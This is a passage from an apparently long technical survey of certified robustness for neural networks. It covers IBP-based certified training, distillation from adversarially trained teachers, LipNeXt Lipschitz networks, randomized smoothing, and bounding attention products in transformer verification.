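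The bounds from hBox also have jumps. Those from Fast-Lin do not, but they are sensitive, meaning that the loss curves so strongly as the weights change that its slope poorly predicts the loss even a short distance away. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one of these properties often made another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts this explanation and proposes smoothing the loss so that training can use tight bounds. The leading methods of 2026 still use IBP.

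For anyone who wants to scale certified training, the paradox is convenient, because the bounds that train best are also the cheapest to compute.

### Learning from a network that cannot be verified

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as the teacher for a student network trained to be verifiable. In both methods, the teacher and student use the same architecture, CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is the usual test case in this field.

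In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the student to imitate the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but mixes the margins instead of the losses. The penalty measures how far the student's hidden values can move from the teacher's values for the unaltered image. The penalty combines the student's values under attack with their IBP bounds, in the same proportions that CC-IBP uses.

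De Palma trained each network six times and verified the trained networks with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks. ImageNet64 consists of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
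|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51 ± 0.25% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89 ± 0.39% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45 ± 0.24% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56 ± 0.15% |
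| | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |

The teacher helps most with standard accuracy. At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy is well within the margin of error.

In AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues train the student to imitate the teacher's answers. They replace the attack term in MTL-IBP with a measure of the difference between the student's class probabilities on the attacked image and the teacher's on the original image. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 10%, this term is lowest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by log 8, or about 2.1. Ordinary adversarial training treats the label as certain, so its loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

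AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255, and 28.19% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. These figures were slightly higher than CC-Dist's, but AD-CERT's standard accuracy was lower in all three settings, by up to four percentage points.

Melis and colleagues also ran both methods with the same teacher, software and settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT scored 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. The comparison is probably unfair to CC-Dist, because the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist scored almost five points higher in De Palma's own experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

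### What a guarantee costs in accuracy

The table compares the AD-CERT students with their teachers to show what is lost with certified training. Each teacher has the same architecture and ε as its student.

| Dataset and ε | Standard, teacher | Standard, student | Under attack, teacher | Under attack, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
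| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The teachers have almost no certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Melis and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, and it proved no teacher robust on any of them. De Palma checked 500 images for a similar teacher at 2/255 and certified 1.2%, compared with 64.4% for the student. Certified training therefore made a practically unverifiable network mostly verifiable. In De Palma's experiment, it lowered standard accuracy by about seven points and empirical robust accuracy by less than three.

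At 8/255, the student loses about 20 points of standard accuracy. It withstands AutoAttack on 36.69% of the images, and the verifier proves robustness on 35.84%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from training, and faster verifiers or longer time limits would not reduce it. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, better verification could add up to about three points.

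Much larger networks trained against attacks with far more data have considerably higher empirical robust accuracy at 8/255 than these teachers, so the gap between the best certified network and the best uncertified one is larger than the table shows.

### Wider and deeper networks

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, three with the standard CNN-7 architecture and three with a wider version, and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, to show what it would be if every image that timed out were robust.

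| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard | Certified | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

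At 2/255, the wide network classifies more images correctly than the standard one, but the verifier proves fewer of them robust. The ranges between certified accuracy and upper limit overlap, so either network could be more robust. About 40% of the wide network's timeouts would have to be robust images for its robust accuracy to reach even the standard network's certified accuracy. Timeouts more than doubled, so widening clearly made verification harder here. On TinyImageNet, the wide network is slightly ahead despite its extra timeouts, and at 8/255 width makes little difference. Each row describes a single trained network, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

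Kaulen submitted the six networks to the 2026 competition as the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, with ten images per network. In earlier runs, α,β-CROWN had taken less than 100 seconds on four of each network's images and 100 to 1,000 seconds on three, and had timed out on the other three. In the competition, it solved 38 of the 60 instances, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so every proof in this benchmark may need branch and bound.

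The 63% solve rate reflects the choice of hard images. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of all 60,000 questions about these networks, but it spent almost 35 days of computing time on the other 2,994 without settling them.

There is less evidence about depth. Kaulen and colleagues trained networks with five, seven and nine layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, including three widths of the seven-layer network. They looked for the Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other has both higher standard accuracy and higher certified accuracy. The wide seven-layer network did very well, but with SABR, the standard-width one made up more than half of the front, especially where certified accuracy was high. They also mention five-layer networks on the fronts, but no nine-layer ones. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may favour smaller networks.

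Researchers have used certified training on deeper networks, including the competition's CIFAR-100 classifiers, which they trained with CROWN bounds. But the experiment by Kaulen and colleagues provides no evidence that going from seven layers to nine improves the combination of accuracy and verifiability. Extra layers usually help in ordinary deep learning, so this is one of the less encouraging results for verifying deep networks.

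### Tuning, random seeds and generated data

Researchers can usually train a network to higher certified accuracy by accepting lower standard accuracy, or the reverse. Most papers report only one setting per method, often with no explanation of the choice. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search of 300 trials for each method and benchmark to find the whole Pareto front. Many older methods turned out to be better than their published results, so part of the apparent progress between methods came from differences in tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP, from 2020, rose from 71.52% to 76.78%, and its certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 59.86%. On TinyImageNet, SABR's certified accuracy rose from 20.46% to 28.86%, and its standard accuracy rose by almost 12 points.

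In the same paper, Kaulen and colleagues criticize the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, though their own main experiments do this to allow comparison with earlier work. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They conclude that published figures substantially overstate how well these networks do on new images. They took the separate images from the training set, so some of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

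Results also depend on the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the seed and stopped each at 99.4% accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network. At ε = 0.007, the average certified accuracy was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. Le and Cao listed 11 papers on certified robustness that gave no confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. They argue that such improvements are unconvincing.

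But they used networks with ordinary training and tested them at radii where certified accuracy falls steeply, from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small difference in robustness between two networks makes a large difference to the score. Certified training seems to give much steadier results. De Palma's confidence intervals for certified accuracy over six runs were at most ±0.5 points. So a ten-point gain is very unlikely to be luck, but a lead of a few tenths of a point, like those among the best methods at 8/255, may well be. Certified training also achieves far more than ordinary training on MNIST. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 93.98% at ε = 0.3, more than 40 times the radius at which the ordinary networks averaged 54.3%.

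More training data might also help. Altstidl and colleagues (2024) added images generated by another AI model to the training set. De Palma notes that this benefited networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, and Le and Cao list the largest improvement as 3.95 points, without a confidence interval. It is still unclear whether generated images would help ReLU networks trained with IBP, since the current leading methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, did not use any.

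### Where the gap is closing

The next table shows how certified accuracy has changed since 2021, with standard accuracy in brackets. The last column gives results for Kaulen's standard-width networks from the competition benchmark. The verifiers and time limits differ somewhat between columns.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, 2021 | MTL-IBP, 2024 | CC-Dist, 2026 | AD-CERT, 2026 | MTL-IBP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
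| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% (66.84%) | 63.24% (80.11%) | 64.43% (81.59%) | 65.08% (79.21%) | 66.04% (83.54%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% (48.94%) | 35.44% (53.35%) | 35.05% (55.18%) | 35.84% (53.69%) | 35.49% (57.19%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% (25.92%) | 26.09% (37.56%) | 27.61% (43.86%) | 28.19% (40.06%) | 27.81% (41.21%) |

At the small radii, the gap has narrowed a good deal. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has risen by 13 points since 2021, and standard accuracy by almost 17. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found another MTL-IBP setting with a certified accuracy of 30.67%, also about 13 points above the 2021 figure. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came between 2021 and 2024, when researchers began to mix IBP with attacks. The newer distillation methods have added less, and MTL-IBP with new settings beats both of them on standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at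 2/255. Tuning the distillation methods as thoroughly would give a fairer measure of how much a teacher adds.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by less than one point in five years, while standard accuracy has improved by about eight points. Kaulen and colleagues found that plain IBP, the oldest method they tested, is still on the Pareto front at this radius, so they want future research to concentrate on larger radii. They suspect that IBP-based training has reached a barrier on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where all methods score about 94%.

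Nobody has proved that a similar barrier exists on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations there. The main evidence is SortNet, a different kind of network whose architecture keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, higher than that of any ReLU network in the table. At 2/255 it reaches only 56.94%, about nine points below the best ReLU network.

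## Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing on large networks

The certified-training experiments above mostly used a seven-layer network on images at most 64 pixels wide. Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing give guarantees for image classifiers with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network, and randomized smoothing takes thousands. Neither method bounds individual neurons, so the number of unstable neurons doesn't affect the amount of computation.

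Both methods usually measure a change to an image by its ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, for pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ₂ distance of 1 is enough to change one value by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, the same distance changes each value by about two thirds of a level.

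### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a classifier answers A when its score f(x) is positive and B when it is negative. If f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, moving the input by a distance ε changes the score by at most Kε. The score therefore keeps its sign at every distance below

|f(x)| / K,

and this is the certified radius.

With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the margin between the top score and each of the others. If K is a Lipschitz bound for the whole list of scores, the margin between two scores changes by at most √2·Kε, because in the worst case one score falls by Kε/√2 while the other rises by the same amount. The certified radius is then the margin between the top two scores divided by √2·K.

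One can find a K for a whole network by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers. The two-neuron network from earlier has y = 1.5 at the point (1, 0). If the inputs change by a and b, the values x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ − 1 change by a + b and a − b. The squares of these changes add up to 2(a² + b²), so the first layer stretches every distance by a factor of √2. The ReLUs have a constant of 1, and the output h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 has a constant of √2. The product is 2, which gives a radius of 1.5/2 = 0.75. In this case the radius is exact, since y = 0 at (1, −0.75).

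The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next layer halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore use layers that stretch all directions equally or almost equally.

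### How LipNeXt keeps changes from growing

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every distance, and so does a product of any number of orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built an image classifier almost entirely out of such matrices. At each position in the image, the network stores a list of numbers called channels. Each block of the network does the following:

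1. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
2. It moves a quarter of the channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, so that neighbouring parts of the image can affect each other. It then mixes the channels again.
3. It replaces three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

Taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart, so no step can magnify a change. The network ends by computing the ℓ₂ length of each channel over the whole image, which cannot magnify a change either.

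Most image classifiers use convolutions instead of shifts. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. When they removed the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. They also avoided attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different positions, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

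An ordinary training step would make the matrices slightly non-orthogonal. Earlier methods rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, which took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead multiply each matrix by a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, but for small steps the first few terms of its power series are accurate enough. After each pass through the training data, they remove the accumulated error by replacing every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

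The certificate assumes exactly orthogonal matrices and exact arithmetic, but training used bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. The rounding problems of ordinary verifiers therefore apply here too, perhaps more strongly.

### What happened as LipNeXt grew

The table gives some of the results. The radii are ℓ₂ distances, so a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, is only enough to change 1,000 pixel values by about one brightness level each.

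| Dataset | Parameters | Radius | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

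The last two rows describe separate networks, each trained for its own radius. At radius 1, LipNeXt is a clear advance, since the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. At radius 36/255, it beats BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, by only half a percentage point. BRONet reached 40.7% when its training set included generated images. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters, although it did not use generated images on ImageNet.

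Hu and colleagues also varied depth and width on a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, at radius 1.

| Layers | Width | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Adding layers helped up to 64, and going from 64 to 128 made almost no difference. This is still much better than the result in the IBP experiments, where nine layers were no improvement on seven. With the number of parameters fixed at a billion, 32 layers worked better than 8 or 128.

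Quadrupling the network's width, which multiplies the number of parameters by 16, raised certified accuracy by about 7 points, or a little under 2 points per doubling of the network's size. On the full ImageNet dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1. If each further doubling added as much, which nobody has tested, a network a thousand times larger would gain about 13 points.

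On CIFAR-10, widening the network from 1,024 to 2,048 raised standard accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones. When they added images generated by a diffusion model to the training set, the wider network reached 54.9% certified accuracy at that radius, and one with twice as many parameters reached 55.8%.

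### Certifying a majority vote

Randomized smoothing puts no restrictions on the network. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f returns most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Lécuyer and colleagues introduced the method as a certified defence, and Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius it guarantees.

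Suppose there are two classes, and f outputs A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. An attacker who moves x by δ shifts the whole cloud of copies by δ. We know only that the region where f outputs A contains a share p of the original cloud. In the worst case, this region contains as little of the shifted cloud as possible.

Compared with the original cloud, the shifted one gets denser the further one goes in the direction of δ. The worst region therefore consists of all the points behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The region behind the boundary contains a share p of the original cloud if the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. It then contains a share

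Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the shifted cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ₂ length of δ. This is more than one half as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% vote gives 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that no formula using only p can guarantee a larger radius, because f might have a flat decision boundary.

With many classes, certification programs usually treat all the rivals as one class, so they can certify nothing unless A gets more than half the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses the more general formula, which uses the runner-up's share as well:

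(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

If A gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the radius is 0.58σ.

The derivation is easy to misapply. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies because the network is unsure about them, and 90% of the remaining copies vote for A. Using p = 0.9 would be a mistake, since only 9% of all copies survived and voted for A, and moving the image can change which copies survive. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example where this mistake leads to a claimed radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. The paper also reports that answers changed within the radii claimed for a published filter. It corrects the mistake by counting the discarded copies in the total.

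### Why the guarantee is only probable

Because nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, a certification program runs the network on n noisy copies of the image and calculates a lower confidence bound on p. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error for each image, so the expected number of false radii among 1,000 images is at most one.

The guarantee also applies only to g. The underlying network f may still misclassify an image that looks identical to x, so a user who wants the guarantee has to use the vote for every prediction. Even the vote can differ from g when it uses few samples. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker can move an image, within its certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied and the program often abstains.

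### The effect of more samples

In the best case, all n noisy copies get the same answer. If the true share is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% confidence, one can therefore rule out any p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, and the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
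| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

At the bottom of the table, ten times as much computation adds only about half a σ to the radius. Extra samples help even less when the vote is divided. If the winning class's true share is 90%, the radius cannot exceed 1.28σ, and 100,000 samples already give about 1.26σ. Beyond that point, computing power is better used to train a network that handles noise well.

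Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for applications that need absolute guarantees. They are right in principle, since a Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error, although it could still be wrong because of rounding or a bug. They also object that lowering the error rate would take many more samples. This objection seems weak, because when all the copies agree, cutting the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius.

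Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to run 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image through a ResNet-50 classifier on one consumer graphics card. The runs are independent, so they are easy to split between several processors.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) avoids most of the runs by replacing the certificate with a quick test, calibrated on a sample of typical images. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the answers with 2,000 runs per image. The quick test approved 56% with one run, after 50 runs to choose the answer. But its guarantee is weaker. On average, the test will approve an attacker-changed answer for at most 5% of future images, but there is no guarantee for any particular image.

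In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with calculations on a linear approximation of the network around the image. This is up to 494 times faster on small devices. They argue that the certificates remain valid, but the confidence bound comes from samples of an approximate distribution, so it is only as reliable as the approximation.

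### Results on ImageNet

A network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing models without retraining. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images, which is what smoothing requires. They passed each noisy copy once through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and gave the result to a classifier with 305 million. *DensePure* (2022) used the same two models but cleaned each copy several times and took a vote over the results.

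| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure*, 2022 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

These figures come from samples of the test images, and each is for the noise level that scored best at that radius. Small differences between rows mean little, because results for the same method differ between papers. *DensePure* reports 59.8% at radius 1 for the method of Carlini and colleagues, five percentage points more than their own paper reports.

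Even so, both methods from 2022 certified more than twice as many images at radius 1 as LipNeXt, which certified 22.4%. Part of this advantage may come from data, since Carlini and colleagues used models trained on additional images.

*DensePure* took 52 minutes per image on one data-centre graphics processor, using 10,000 noisy copies, when Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They trained a single network to give similar internal representations to the same image at different noise levels, so that it can classify a noisy copy in one run. They report certified accuracies averaging 5.3 points above those of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6 points above at larger radii, with 85 times less computation. Certified accuracy was still rising with model size and training batch size when they stopped.

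Average certified radius, a popular measure of progress in this field, is misleading. It is averaged over all test images, with wrong answers counted as zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is robust at any distance, so a few correct answers can earn it a high average. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that training methods had raised this average while making networks less robust on difficult images. They set a new record for the measure on CIFAR-10 by deliberately ignoring difficult images.

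### Choosing the noise for each image

A large noise level σ allows large radii but hides more of the image, so no single σ gives the best results at both small and large radii. Choosing σ separately for each image would be useful.

But an attacker could then change the choice of σ, which the proof does not allow for. In high dimensions, even a tiny change in σ matters. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the ℓ₂ length of the noise is about 388σ and typically varies by only about 0.7σ. Raising σ by 1% adds almost 4σ to the length, so the two noise distributions barely overlap, and a worst-case classifier could treat them completely differently. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs an example in which an earlier adaptive method gives a certified radius that is far too large, because σ changes within that radius.

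*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this problem by also certifying the choice of σ. One smoothed classifier picks a noise level from a short list and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. A second uses that noise level to classify the image and certifies its answer within its own radius. Inside the smaller of the two radii, σ is constant and the standard proof applies. The two chances of error add up, so each step is allowed half of the total 0.1%. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean.

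The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies. Multiscale is an earlier adaptive method.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

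The dual method beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but fixed noise with σ = 0.5 does slightly better than both. However, it certifies nothing at radius 2, because 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 1.6 at this noise level. The dual method is therefore a compromise between the two noise levels. On CIFAR-10, it took 60% more time than ordinary smoothing.

### The problem of high dimensions

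At a fixed σ, the noise vector gets longer as the number of pixels grows, so noisy copies of an image can fall outside the correct class. Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius 10 around an image. The noise stays inside the ball if σ is below about 0.18 for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, but σ has to be below about 0.026 for an image with 150,528 values. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calculates a similar example in which the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the dimension rises. It also shows that the region the smoothed classifier assigns to a class can shrink, and finally vanish, as σ increases.

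Cohen and colleagues reply that classifiers can tolerate more noise in real images at higher resolution. Enlarging an image from 56 to 224 pixels on each side turns every original pixel into a block of 16. Averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so a classifier can tolerate four times as much noise, and the certified radius can be four times as large.

The ImageNet results support this reply. At radius 1, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of ImageNet images but at most 35.5% of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. However, enlarging pictures also makes the ℓ₂ distance between any two of them four times as large. The reply therefore shows that smoothing can keep up with higher resolution, but not that higher resolution strengthens the guarantee.

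The problem is harder when every pixel may change a little, as in the local robustness benchmarks of earlier sections. Changing all d input values by ε moves the input an ℓ₂ distance of ε√d. A guarantee for changes of up to 2/255 in every value therefore requires an ℓ₂ radius of 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. For 8/255, the required radii are 1.7 and 12.

At the smaller of these sizes, smoothing does well on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier had a certified accuracy of 65.5% at radius 0.5, about the same as the best IBP-trained network at 2/255. But at radius 1.75, no classifier in Sun and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison reaches 10%, whereas IBP-trained networks certify about 35% of images at 8/255. On ImageNet, a radius of 12 is far larger than any in the results above. Lipschitz certificates based on ℓ₂ distance convert in the same way,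 so LipNeXt's radius of 1 covers a change of less than one brightness level in every pixel value.

### What these methods cannot prove

Both methods avoid the worst-case difficulty of exact verification by changing what is verified. A Lipschitz certificate is useful only for a network designed for it, which so far has meant giving up attention and ordinary convolutions. Smoothing works with any network, but its guarantee applies to a vote over noisy copies of the input and doesn't cover how the network behaves without noise. Verifying an existing network exactly as it runs still requires the methods in the earlier sections.

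Robustness to small ℓ₂ changes is also a narrow specification. Researchers have adapted smoothing to image deformations, object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel), in work cited by *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026). For text, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words or word fragments instead of adding noise. Each extension needs its own kind of random change and its own proof, and most still guarantee only that an output stays the same, or nearly so, when an input changes slightly.

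A specification such as "the controller never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left" applies to a region of inputs. One could cover the region with small balls and certify the correct answer in each. With five inputs and ten balls along each input dimension, this would take about 100,000 certificates, which is feasible. But the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the approach is infeasible for images.

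## Verification of transformers and language models

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The embeddings then pass through attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, alternating with ordinary layers of neurons, which process each token separately. Finally, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

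The methods described so far can bound the ordinary layers. Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

### Products and softmax

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i gives token j the score

a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the lists. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing each e^(a_ij) by the sum of all of them. The head's output for token i is the average of the values v_j with these weights. Linear bounds are exact for a layer that multiplies its inputs by constants, but in attention both factors of each score vary, and the weights then multiply values that also vary.

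Verifiers relax a product with planes, much as they relax a ReLU with lines. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, then

qk ≥ k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L and qk ≥ k_U q + q_U k − q_U k_U,

because neither (q − q_L)(k − k_L) nor (q_U − q)(k_U − k) can be negative. Two similar planes bound the product from above. Shi and colleagues extended CROWN-style bounds to transformers in 2020. According to Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, their method always used the first of the two lower planes.

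An attention head with two tokens, whose queries and keys are single numbers, shows what this loses. Let x be an input between −1 and 1, let the first token's query and key both equal x, and let the second token's key be 0. The first token's score for itself is x², and its score for the second token is 0. Since x² is never negative, the first token's attention weight on itself is at least half. Suppose the specification requires this weight to be at least 40%.

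| Lower bound on x² | Lowest value | Guaranteed weight |
|---|---|---|
| First plane, −2x − 1 | −3 | 5% |
| Second plane, 2x − 1 | −3 | 5% |
| Average of the two planes | −1 | 27% |
| Split at x = 0, best plane in each half | 0 | 50% |

The planes ignore the dependence between q and k, so they allow q = 1 and k = −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic also ignores this dependence but gives a bound of −1, so a badly chosen plane can be worse than the crudest method.

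Liu and colleagues mix the two planes and use gradient ascent to adjust the proportion for each product, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of its ReLU bounds. Huang, Wei and colleagues also developed adjustable bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. In the example, no mixture gives a bound better than −1, so the verifier has to split.

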